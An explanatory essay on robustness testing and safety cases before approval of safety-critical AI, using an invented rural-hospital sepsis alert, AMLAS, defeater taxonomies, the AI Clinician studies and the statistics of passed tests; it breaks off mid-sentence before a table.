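# Robustness Testing Before the Approval of Safety-Critical AI, with Clinical Decision Support as the Main Case

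## Safety cases, robustness tests and approval

An AI system is safety-critical when its mistakes can injure or kill people. Examples include software that steers a car and software that tells a nurse which patient is about to deteriorate. Before selling such a system, a company usually has to persuade an official body that it is safe enough for a stated use, and the company relies heavily on test results to do so. Many of those results come from conditions close to those in which the company built the system. A robustness test measures how far performance falls when the inputs, patients, equipment or setting change in a specified way.

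### A sepsis alert for a rural hospital

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians or patients advice or predictions about diagnosis or treatment. An invented example is an alert for sepsis. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) describes sepsis as life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. When it progresses to septic shock, more than 40% of patients die in hospital.

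A company trains a model on the records of adult inpatients at two city teaching hospitals. Every hour, the software reads each patient's age, heart rate, temperature, blood pressure and blood results, including lactate, which tends to rise in severe sepsis. It computes the probability that the patient has sepsis and alerts the nurse if that probability is above a fixed threshold. The company then tests the alert on other patients from the same two hospitals, whose records it had kept out of the training. The alert catches 80% of those with sepsis and wrongly flags 10% of those without. Based on these results, the company offers the software to a small rural hospital.

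The company also has to state the system's intended use, including its purpose, patients, users and setting. Suppose it writes "to prompt nurses to check adult inpatients on general wards for sepsis". This statement covers the rural hospital, which has adult inpatients on general wards, even though none of its patients appear in the data.

The intended use can also determine whether a regulator oversees the software at all. US law excludes some decision support from the definition of a medical device, provided among other things that a clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. In its non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration says it does not intend to enforce device rules on software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency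 keeps the same software under oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. It also treats software as a device if it detects sepsis and raises an alarm, which leaves a nurse little time to check the reasoning behind it.

The developer needs approval, which here means any official permission to market the system. (The law uses narrower terms, such as clearance, authorisation and certification, and the differences sometimes matter.) The developer builds the alert, tests it and submits the evidence. In the United States, the FDA, a government agency, judges that evidence. In the European Union, private certification bodies do much of this work for medical devices; governments designate them and developers pay their fees. The hospital then decides whether to buy the alert, connects it to its own records and trains its staff. Postmarket monitoring, which means checking the system's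 performance and harms in use, follows the sale.

In England, hospitals formally share the safety work with manufacturers. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 covers how manufacturers manage clinical risk, and DCB0160 covers how the organisations deploying the systems manage it. For now, health and care bodies must "have regard to" these standards, a weaker duty than having to comply. Focus groups that NHS England ran in 2025 identified AI governance as one of the critical gaps in both standards.

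### How the rural hospital can differ

Write x for everything the alert reads about a patient, and y for whether the patient has sepsis (1) or not (0). Each hospital has a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the frequency of every combination of readings and disease. Distribution shift means that this joint distribution differs between the data on which the company developed the alert and the data the alert meets in use. *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift* (2026) uses the same general definition. To say more, one has to split the joint distribution, and there are two ways to do it:

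P(x, y) = P(y|x) · P(x) = P(x|y) · P(y)

The standard types of shift each change one factor and hold its partner fixed.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. For example, the rural hospital's patients may be older, but a patient of a given age with given readings is as likely to have sepsis there as in the city. An alert that had learned P(y|x) perfectly would still give every patient the right probability, but a real alert learns it only approximately. If the city data contained few people over 85, the alert's estimates are least reliable for that age group, which is more common at the rural hospital.

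In prior probability shift, also called label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not. Suppose sepsis looks the same in city and rural inpatients, but 10% of city inpatients have it and only 4% of rural ones do. Because P(x|y) is fixed, the company's two headline figures stay the same. The alert still catches 80% of sepsis cases and still wrongly flags 10% of other patients. Among 1,000 city patients, it gives 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so nearly half are right. Among 1,000 rural patients, it gives 32 correct alerts and 96 false ones, so only one in four is right, a difference a nurse would notice.

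The probabilities also become inaccurate. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of sepsis given the readings are proportional to the odds before seeing them, which have fallen from 10:90 to 4:96. Readings that justify a probability of 30% for a city patient therefore justify about 14% in the rural hospital. P(y|x) has changed too, purely because the disease is rarer. Each type of shift assumes that something stays fixed, but a change in one term usually changes others.

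In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same readings indicate a different risk. In the pure case, P(x) stays the same. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives an example that applies well to the alert. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they already suspect sepsis, so a model trained on their records learns to treat the order as a sign of the disease. If the rural hospital orders lactate for every admission, the order no longer reflects a doctor's suspicion, and the alert overestimates the risk. Hospitals can also differ in how they treat patients or in unrecorded patient characteristics. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) gives both as causes of concept shift between cancer cohorts.

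In the lactate example, P(x) has also changed, because more rural records now contain a lactate result. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that several components change together more often than not in healthcare. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the term "clinical presence shift" for one common combination, in which staff change what they record and when. This alters the recorded inputs and their relation to the outcome even if the patients are no different.

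A rural laboratory that closes at night would produce this kind of shift. Depending on how a model handles missing data, it may rate a patient as low risk simply because nobody has run the tests. This error could be dangerous because it reassures the clinician, who then puts off the tests. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes this loop as a theoretical risk, but one that most existing sepsis algorithms probably carry.

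The company can know which term changed and still not know what to do about it. Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis model of their own that fails at a second hospital. Investigators notice that the inputs differ and try the standard correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to the training patients who resemble the new ones, but it barely helps. The two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient produces different numbers in each, and the remedy is to calibrate the measurements. A robustness test that changes only the mix of patients could have missed this problem.

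A sepsis alert can also become less reliable without being moved to a new hospital. In 2016, medicine redefined sepsis by signs of failing organs instead of signs of inflammation, and that changed which patients count as having it. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* measures the effect of drift over time by testing a model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 admissions, 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more sepsis case and raised seven more false alarms than its earlier performance would suggest. Change can also come much faster. In April 2020, within a month of its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the alerts from a widely used commercial sepsis model after nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*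 suggests dataset shift as a possible but unproven cause.

### Robustness and its near relations

*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) found eight distinct meanings of "robustness" across 274 studies, including resistance to noisy inputs, missing data, mislabelled training examples, new populations and deliberate attack. A developer who reports that a model is "robust" therefore tells readers little without specifying what it is robust against.

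Robustness is most easily confused with average accuracy. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, takes its definitions of accuracy and robustness from an international standard. Accuracy is the closeness of results to the true values, while robustness is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". A system can have one without the other. An alert triggered by a coin flip would perform the same in every hospital and be useless in all of them, while an alert with excellent average accuracy at two hospitals may perform far worse at a third. NIST also extends robustness to uses that nobody anticipated, which is a sensible goal but hard to test, because a test needs a change that someone can specify.

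Fairness between groups concerns gaps among patients, which can exist without any shift. If the alert misses sepsis more often in women, and equally so in the city and the country, it is unfair but robust. Fairness and robustness overlap when the mix of groups changes, because poor performance in a group that is small at one hospital lowers the average more at another hospital where that group is larger.

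Robustness is harder to separate from cybersecurity, which deals with adversaries who corrupt the training data or alter an input to force a wrong answer. NIST classifies such attacks under security, while many machine-learning researchers call resistance to them "adversarial robustness". The rural hospital is more likely to have trouble with an old monitor than with an attack.

Finally, software reliability means that the program performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. An alert that crashes regularly is unreliable. Computing the wrong risk for half the ward is a different problem, which uptime figures cannot reveal because the alert may still run without interruption. Usage varies here too, and one ISO/IEC international standard classes robustness as a part of reliability.

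None of these properties is the same as safety. Habli and colleagues complain that engineers often treat AI safety as a matter of robustness and fail to trace how technical weaknesses could harm patients. A drop in the alert's detection rate might harm nobody at a hospital where nurses check every patient hourly, but it could kill people on a ward where staff have cut back on checks because they trust the alert.

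Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, examined more than 50 large general-purpose models trained on biomedical data. About 31% came with no robustness assessment. The most common evidence, in a third of the models, was consistent performance across several datasets, which Xian and colleagues consider weak because the relationship between the datasets is generally unknown. Only about 10% were evaluated on data from external sites. These are mostly research models, so the figures do not describe products that have gone through approval.

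### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The idea is older than medical AI. Britain's Ministry of Defence, in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), requires "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case", and uses it as the documentary evidence for any outside regulator whose approval a project needs. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, builds safety cases from claims about the system, evidence, and arguments that link the two. For the sepsis alert a very short one might run:

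- Claim: the alert is acceptably safe for prompting nurses to check adult inpatients on general wards for sepsis.
- Argument: an alert is acceptably safe for this purpose if it catches at least 75% of cases and wrongly flags at most 15% of other patients, and this one will do about as well on other general wards as on the wards where the company tested it.
- Evidence: on held-back records from two city teaching hospitals, the alert caught 80% of cases and wrongly flagged 10% of other patients.

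The 75% and 15% are acceptance criteria, the performance levels that the company set before the test as the standard for passing. The alert meets them. But the argument also contains a prediction about wards the company has never seen, which the evidence does not address. Robustness tests examine that prediction. The company could delete the lactate results, shift the blood pressures as a different monitor would, or reweight the records towards older patients. It could also do an external validation, measuring performance on real data from sites that played no part in development. A bad result would be a defeater, a specific reason to doubt some part of the case. The company could then repair the alert or narrow the intended use to large teaching hospitals and lose the rural sale.

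The criteria are also questionable. Under the prior probability shift described earlier, the alert would meet both criteria at the rural hospital even though three in four of its alarms would be false. Whether that is acceptably safe depends on how nurses respond after repeated false alarms, which the argument omits. One purpose of writing a safety case is to expose such omissions.

Real safety cases are much longer and usually start from specific harms. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards as the first step in a safety assurance exercise on the AI Clinician, a research system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Under ISO's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2025), a hospital can take over the manufacturer's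 case and extend it to its own equipment, staff and routines. For example, the rural hospital might add that its laboratory closes at night.

Many regulators do not require a document called a safety case. They review a file containing the intended use, a risk analysis, test reports and the proposed labelling, which together still amount to a safety argument. A company that submits results from two city hospitals to support a general intended use is assuming that those results will hold elsewhere. If the file does not state that assumption, a reviewer has to notice it unaided. The format also affects who can see the safety argument. In England, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, a manufacturer must share its clinical safety case report with the hospital that deploys the system, but may keep its ordinary device risk file private and disclose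 only the risks that remain.

How much a regulator should rely on robustness tests before approval depends on whether they find flaws that ordinary testing misses and whether pressure to launch weakens them. Launch pressure is a concern because the company waiting to sell the system often chooses which changes to test and what counts as a pass.

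## How a robustness test supports or defeats a safety case

Written out with its unstated steps, the company's argument for the sepsis alert runs like this:

1. The company knows the hazards, meaning the ways in which the alert could contribute to harm. It has listed two: the alert misses a patient with sepsis, or it flags a patient without sepsis who then gets unnecessary treatment.
2. Each hazard yields a performance requirement, and an alert that meets the requirements keeps the harm acceptably rare. For this alert, they are the 75% floor on detection and the 15% ceiling on false alarms.
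3. The test data represent the intended use.
4. On those data, the alert met the requirements.
5. Therefore the risk of using the alert as intended is acceptable.

An ordinary accuracy test is evidence for line 4. Lines 1 to 3 rest largely on judgement, and the conclusion depends on all four lines being true. Someone who is 90% sure of each line, and treats the lines as independent, should be only about 66% sure that all four are true (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar calculation for part of an argument that a general-purpose AI model would not help cyberattackers. To be 95% confident in that part, a developer would need 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. Barrett, Fox and colleagues expect this level to be very hard to reach for a component that is a judgement about the future, as line 3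 is.

A conclusion may still be true even if one of its premises is false. For example, nurses' hourly checks may catch what the alert misses. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) therefore classifies each claim in a safety case as true, false or unsupported. A failed test can show that the claim it directly tested is false, but the broader claims that rely on it become unsupported. The company still has to show that the alert is safe, and it cannot do so while that claim is unsupported.

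Bloomfield and colleagues also discuss how to judge what a piece of evidence is worth. One measure, due to the statistician I. J. Good, is

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

where C is the claim and E is the evidence. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Let C be the claim that the alert works adequately in rural hospitals. With invented numbers, an alert that works there has a 95% chance of passing a test on city records, but an alert that fails there might still have a 90% chance of passing. The natural logarithm of 0.95/0.90 is about 0.05, so the pass is almost worthless as evidence for C. On records from a rural hospital the two chances might be 90% and 15%. A pass then scores about 1.8, and a failure about −2.1. A robustness test is useful to the extent that a bad system would probably fail it.

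Different tests can break different lines of the argument, and the appropriate repair differs too.

| What the company does | Line at risk | Possible responses to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes night-time blood results | 3 | Retrain on records with gaps, or warn the nurse when results are missing |
| Shifts blood pressures as an older monitor would | 3 | Calibrate the readings at each hospital, or restrict the alert to listed monitors |
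| Gives more weight to patients over 85 | 3 | Collect more data on them and retrain, or exclude them from the intended use |
| Runs the alert on real records from a rural hospital | 3 | Find the cause and repair it, or sell only to large teaching hospitals |
| Recalculates false alarms for a ward where sepsis is rarer | 2 | Add a limit on false alarms per true one, and change the alert threshold |
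| Watches nurses use the alert on a busy simulated ward | 1 or 2 | Add the new hazard and a safeguard, or withdraw the alert if care gets worse |

Retraining produces a different model, so the company has to repeat the tests that the old one passed. The table does not include this extra work. Narrowing the intended use takes less engineering work, but it helps only if hospitals respect the new limits. The company could also lower the 75% requirement after seeing the result, but that would repair the safety case only if there is a clinical reason why 75% was wrong in the first place.

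### Building the argument alongside the model

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), sets out a method for assembling this kind of argument during development. The method, usually called AMLAS, has six stages, which produce 34 pieces of safety evidence according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a system that brakes for pedestrians. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, by Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), explains the stages using the example of software that finds stop signs in video from a car's camera.

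In stage 1, the team describes the component, the system around it and the environment, and works out the component's safety requirements. The team does this without referring to machine learning. For a stop-sign detector, the software must correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. AMLAS assumes that earlier safety work on the whole vehicle identified the right requirements, so line 1 of the sepsis argument comes from outside the method.

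Stage 2 turns these requirements into ones that engineers can test on a model, and it is the first stage to cover robustness. AMLAS calls for at least one performance requirement and one robustness requirement. For the stop signs, the performance requirement is a score of at least 0.90 on a standard measure of how well the model finds signs, avoids false detections and locates signs accurately. The robustness requirement is that the score stays at 0.90 or above across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and daylight, and when signs are partly hidden or damaged. Experts on the setting choose those ranges. The sepsis company would set similar requirements for missing blood results, older monitors and older patients.

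Stage 3 concerns data, which should be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. To be complete and meet the robustness requirement, the data has to include every condition listed in stage 2. In the example, there are too few images with heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. Because the images come from Germany, the team also has to remove signs that do not exist on British roads. It withholds the verification data from the people who build the model.

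In stage 4, the developers train many candidate models, test them on a separate internal set and record why they chose one. This choice is partly a safety decision, because a model that misses fewer signs may also report more that aren't there.

Stage 5 is the main robustness test. The verification data should over-represent realistic, difficult conditions, such as fog or a half-hidden sign in poor light. The team can also add fog to the images in steps until the score drops below 0.90. In an illustrative plot, this happens at 0.5 on the fog scale. The safety argument then holds only if the car will normally encounter less fog than that. For some models, engineers can prove mathematically that no sufficiently small change to a given input will alter the answer. However, such proofs require too much computation for many industrial networks, and a mathematically small change may not correspond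 to anything that happens on a road.

In stage 6, the team puts the model into the real system. The car's computer may need a compressed version, so the team reruns the verification on that computer. The team also records its assumptions about the inputs and builds monitors to detect when those assumptions fail. It would discover a hospital's old blood pressure monitor at this stage at the latest, though it would be better to find it in stage 2. A failure in stage 5 can send the team back to revise the robustness requirements and collect more data.

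Paterson and colleagues cite several published uses of AMLAS, including a wildfire alert, as some evidence that the method is applicable. That is weaker than evidence that it reduces harm. Their open questions include how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify data standards on safety grounds. Both concern line 2 or line 3, where robustness tests are weakest.

### Finding defeaters and settling them

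*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters (reasons to doubt a safety case) by target. A rebutting defeater gives a reason why a claim may be false, such as an audit in which the alert missed half the cases on a ward. An undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence, such as wrong diagnoses in the test records. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence, such as the objection that city wards are unlike rural ones. Robustness tests investigate this last objection most often.

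*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) divides defeaters more finely, into seven categories, with examples from small drones. One category is logical fallacies, such as concluding that a drone has enough power for an eight-minute flight after watching two one-minute flights. This is similar to the sepsis company's inference from two city hospitals. Contextual defeaters arise in operation, such as a misconfigured battery monitor. Evidence validity defeaters concern data and tests, such as a wind model whose training data omitted the effect of tall buildings. The remaining categories are faulty requirements, structural weaknesses such as the lack of a backup transmitter, deliberate attack, and uncertainty.

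A reviewer could use the list as a checklist. For the alert, it would quickly prompt questions about monitors, missing results and false alarms. But the list is based on only six safety arguments from ten papers. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap and that a fixed list could discourage people from looking for anything new.

Teams also lose track of defeaters, or record them too vaguely for others to assess. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws 16 documentation criteria from 46 papers and presents a standard form based on them. The form records what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, how the team will deal with it, and its status, such as open, mitigated or residual. One sample card concerns a drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument relied on the assumption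 that more sensors meant more reliability, but when the sensors were badly calibrated, combining them amplified their shared errors. In two of eight test flights, the drone took evasive action late. The card lists a partial fix that is unavailable on some aircraft, and marks the defeater as open. Gohar and colleagues have not yet run user studies, so it is not known whether the cards improve reviews.

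Suppose a reviewer raises this defeater about the rural laboratory that closes at night: "The alert will miss too many cases at night where no blood results are available." Bloomfield and colleagues call this a doubt until someone investigates it, and even a doubt is enough to leave the claim it targets unsupported. To settle it, the company could delete all blood results reported between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m. from its held-back records and run the alert again. If the alert now catches 62% of night-time cases, which is below 75%, the company has confirmed the doubt, or "sustained" the defeater, and must change either the alert or the argument.

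The company retrains the model on records with similar gaps. It also adds a safeguard that replaces any low-risk score with a notice when recent blood results are missing. On fresh records with the same deletions, the retrained model catches 77% of night-time cases and wrongly flags 13% of other patients. The company can now refute the original defeater, and it keeps both the defeater and its response on file for later reviewers.

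A good reviewer would probably also object that deleting laboratory results from the city records does not recreate the care patients would have received without those results. The city laboratory was open, and doctors acted on the results that the company later deleted. A patient with high lactate got fluids at 2 a.m., and the blood pressure at 3 a.m. reflects that treatment. In the rural hospital, nobody would have known about the lactate, so the 3 a.m. reading might look quite different. Records from a hospital whose laboratory really closes would address this objection better.

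Some doubt may remain even then, because a few patients may have early sepsis that shows only in their blood, and no alert can find them without a blood test. Bloomfield and colleagues allow a developer to explicitly accept such a flaw as a residual risk if it is "suitably insignificant". In their logic, an accepted residual risk counts as false, like a refuted defeater, and no longer blocks the top claim. The logic cannot determine which risks are insignificant, so the outcome depends heavily on who decides.

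### The AI Clinician

The most detailed published example for sepsis, by Festor and colleagues, starts from hazards. It applies parts of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The AI Clinician used reinforcement learning to learn from records of past treatment which doses tended to lead to the highest reward. The reward originally depended on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care.

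The four hazards were too little or too much of each treatment. Festor and colleagues used expert opinion and the medical literature to turn these hazards into four scenarios that a computer could look for in MIMIC-III, a large intensive-care database. Blood pressure here is mean arterial pressure in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

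| Unsafe choice | Times the situation arose | Times clinicians made the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A. No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour, with blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B. Maximum vasopressor dose, with blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C. No fluid, with blood pressure at most 55 and central venous pressure at most 5 | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D. Maximum fluid dose, with blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15 and more than 10 litres of fluid already accumulated | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

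Clinicians made one of these choices at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points (2.2%). (The rows add up to slightly more than this total, presumably because the scenarios overlap.) The original AI Clinician did so 20,079 times, or 6.6% less often. It was significantly safer than the clinicians in scenarios A, B and D, but the difference in C could have been due to chance. Medicine has no agreed definition of dangerously low or high blood pressure, so Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison with a range of cut-offs and found the same pattern. This was a modest robustness test of line 2, the step from a hazard to a number.

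They then subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a decision matched one of the four scenarios, a penalty they chose by trial and error. The retrained system made 18,929 unsafe choices, 12% fewer than the clinicians and about 6% fewer than the earlier version. It recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, perhaps to treat low blood pressure that the earlier version had left untreated. Its estimated overall value fell from 99.5 to 90 on a scale where the clinicians scored about 0. Some of that fall was inevitable because the new reward included penalties that the old one did not.

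Festor and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the "unsafe" choices harmed anyone, because it is hard to infer from old records what would have happened under different treatment. Some of the clinicians' choices were probably deliberate. Doctors may raise blood pressure after certain brain haemorrhages, and the data probably still included some dying patients whose low pressure staff left untreated, despite efforts to exclude them. The scenarios also omit other hazards, such as giving extra fluid to someone with heart failure. The study did not cover testing in the field, and Festor and colleagues describe the original AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was never meant to be used as it stood.

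The 12% figure has another problem as evidence in a safety case. The counts come from the training data, and the retraining penalised the same four choices that the test counted. The study shows that a developer can turn hazards into measurable requirements and train a system to meet them somewhat better. It neither supports nor defeats line 3, because nobody tested the retrained system on patients from another hospital or with altered inputs.

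### Sudden changes in dose

A related York study found a much larger flaw. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) adapted another published reinforcement-learning model that recommends fluids and vasopressors. Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant considered what would happen if each treatment step were omitted, done unnecessarily, done late or done wrongly. They identified six hazards in giving vasopressors, including a sudden change between consecutive doses, which can make blood pressure rise or fall sharply or disturb the heart's rhythm. They listed 19 possible causes of the sudden change, from a kinked line to a doctor who accepts bad advice because it came from a computer.

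Jia and colleagues then looked for dose jumps of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in the treatment of 2,160 test patients. Clinicians had made such a jump in 60 patients (3%), while the model recommended one for 756 patients (35%). The developers of the published model had checked that its advice looked sensible, but checking average performance gives no particular reason to compare each dose with the previous one. Jia and colleagues made that comparison because of the hazard analysis.

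Jia and colleagues gave the model a new input, the change from the previous dose, and added a penalty for large jumps during training. The number of patients with a jump fell to 170 (8%). They concluded that this met their requirement that sudden changes be "close to clinician practice". But 8% is nearly three times the clinicians' rate, and they had never specified how close it had to be. A numerical acceptance criterion, fixed in advance, would have settled whether 8% was acceptable. They also used the same 2,160 patients to find the flaw and to test the repair, whereas AMLAS would call for separate verification data.

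The safety case by Jia and colleagues relies on the model together with pump alarms, nurses who question odd orders, and a procedure in which the doctor chooses a dose before seeing the computer's advice. They worked out the argument in detail for one hazard and left the others for later.

### Unlisted hazards, biased authors and simple rules

The most serious objection to tests derived from a list of hazards is that they can miss hazards nobody thought to list. If nobody had thought of sudden dose changes, for example, nobody would have counted them. Structured searches like the York team's and checklists of defeaters reduce this problem, but neither can guarantee a complete list. Gohar and colleagues' taxonomy includes a category for "unknown unknowns", but that does not help anyone find them. Paterson and colleagues describe a decision-support system for prostate cancer whose developers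 applied AMLAS and still met new hazards in clinical use. In one, the system correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue on its map.

External validation is a partial answer because a new hospital differs in ways that nobody had to list beforehand. It would have exposed the rural lactate problem even if no one at the company had thought about laboratory hours. But the company would still see only the outcomes it chose to measure. A study that counted correct cancer diagnoses would have missed the incomplete tissue maps, no matter how many hospitals it included.

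The second objection is that a company writing its own safety case will look for reasons to believe it. Gohar and colleagues link several aviation accidents partly to flawed safety cases that inspired too much confidence, citing the official review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan. Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to deliberately generate doubts and pursue them vigorously. Barrett and colleagues think this is insufficient because developers have blind spots about their own systems. They recommend outside challengers whose explicit job is to find flaws. That seems right, particularly for choosing robustness tests, because an employee can run a test honestly but have unknowingly chosen changes that the model handles well.

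More documentation does not necessarily strengthen a safety case. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer fills the record with minor doubts (defeaters) that it can easily refute and leaves out the serious ones. A reviewer who receives a long list of resolved defeaters should ask who raised them and whether any led the developer to change the product.

Expert rules about unsafe treatments can't replace the AI Clinician, because they exclude bad choices without identifying the best one. The system chooses among 25 dose combinations, with five levels for each of two treatments. A rule against the maximum vasopressor dose still leaves 20 combinations, and experts disagree about which is best. Festor and colleagues likewise say that there is no consensus on ideal treatment, but that some decisions are "obviously" dangerous.

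However, the objection does expose a weakness in relying on retraining. The penalty left 18,929 unsafe recommendations in place, and a simple rule outside the model could have blocked all of them. That rule would also have blocked the occasional deliberate exception, such as the patient with a brain haemorrhage, so a warning that a doctor can override may be better. The objection is even stronger for the sepsis alert, because nurses could use a short rule based on blood pressure, breathing rate and mental state, which does not depend on when a laboratory opens. If the alert cannot beat that rule on rural patients, the hospital should use the rule.

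## What a passed test can prove statistically

A robustness test uses a limited number of cases, so a bad system can pass it by luck. A few short formulas show how large a flaw a system could still have after passing. They all assume that the test cases are a fair sample of the cases the system will handle in use, which is often the weakest part of the argument.

### Rare failures

Suppose the sepsis company tests the safeguard it added for missing blood results, which should replace a low-risk score with a notice. It runs the alert on n independent patients with missing results, and the notice appears every time. If the safeguard really fails in a fraction p of such patients, the chance of a clean run is

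(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. It is approximately −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 clean cases, the upper limit is about 1%. A safeguard that fails one patient in 100 would get through 300 cases without a failure about 5% of the time. If hospitals use the alert on 20,000 patients with missing results each year, a 1% failure rate means 200 reassuring scores that should not have appeared.

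The required number of cases grows quickly as the tolerable failure rate shrinks. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a developer needs 299 clean cases to bring the upper limit on the failure rate below 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. With one failure, the developer would need about 470 cases instead of 299 to get below 1%.

Kaur writes about tests that try to provoke language models into harmful answers, but the formulas apply to any pass-or-fail test. They also give the two probabilities compared in I. J. Good's measure of evidence. A run of 300 cases without a failure is about 4.5 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. The same run is only 1.16 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it is weak evidence for the lower of those two rates. A regulator can use the same comparison to set a sample size based on its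 tolerance for error. If it starts from even odds and considers a wrong approval 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, it needs 915 cases without a failure to choose between 1% and 0.5%, and 9,204 to choose between 0.1% and 0.05%.

All these numbers assume independent cases. The alert produces a score every hour, so the company could easily report 300 cases that came from 30 patients. The standard correction divides the number of cases by

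1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of cases per patient and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten cases per patient and a correlation of only 0.1, 300 cases are worth about 158, and the upper limit rises to roughly 1.9%. Consecutive hours in the same patient are probably much more alike than that. Kaur finds a similar ambiguity in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a language model, which reports four problem prompts out of 328. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Readers therefore can't work out how often a user would receive one.

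A test that searches for failures can provide much more evidence per attempt. Suppose engineers keep varying the inputs to try to make a system fail, and this search finds a serious fault in 90% of unacceptable systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A single search that finds nothing then multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to do the same if unacceptable systems fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. However, the 90% is invented, and developers rarely measure the real rate. The sepsis company could measure it by disabling the safeguard in copies of the software and counting how often its engineers notice. It must also count a search of 100 attempts as one trial, because each attempt depends on the last.

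### Subgroups and disease frequency

The company may also want to say that the alert works for patients over 85. To estimate a sensitivity s, the share of sepsis cases that the alert catches, to within a margin d with 95% confidence, it needs approximately

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / d²

patients with sepsis. For a sensitivity of 0.80 and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 246. Patients without sepsis don't count towards this total. If 5% of inpatients over 85 have sepsis, the company needs records from about 4,900 of them. Separate estimates for men and women in four age bands would take nearly 40,000 patients.

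Even 246 sepsis cases may be too few for a good alert to pass a strict test. If the acceptance criterion requires the whole 95% interval to be above 75%, an alert with a true sensitivity of 80% would pass only about half the time, because the lower end of its interval would be close to 75% on average. Raising its chance of passing to 80% takes about 560 sepsis cases, or more than 11,000 patients at the same frequency of sepsis. In a subgroup with 40 sepsis cases, the margin is about 12 points, so an observed sensitivity of 80% is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 68% to 92%, a range that includes both good and clearly inadequate alerts.

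In its 2022 guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images, the FDA asks for estimates and confidence intervals for important subgroups. It does not ask developers to make those groups large enough for statistical significance unless they make specific claims about them. This is a practical compromise, because demanding thousands of patients for every subgroup would keep many useful products off the market. But a product's intended use can then include people over 85 even when there is very little evidence about them.

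One way to reduce the cost is to add extra sepsis cases to the test data. The FDA guidance permits this kind of enrichment for images but warns that the results may not carry over to the intended population. The share of alerts that are right is especially misleading in enriched data. With sensitivity s, specificity c (the share of patients without sepsis whom the alert correctly leaves alone) and disease frequency f, that share is

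sf / [sf + (1 − c)(1 − f)]

For a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, it changes as follows:

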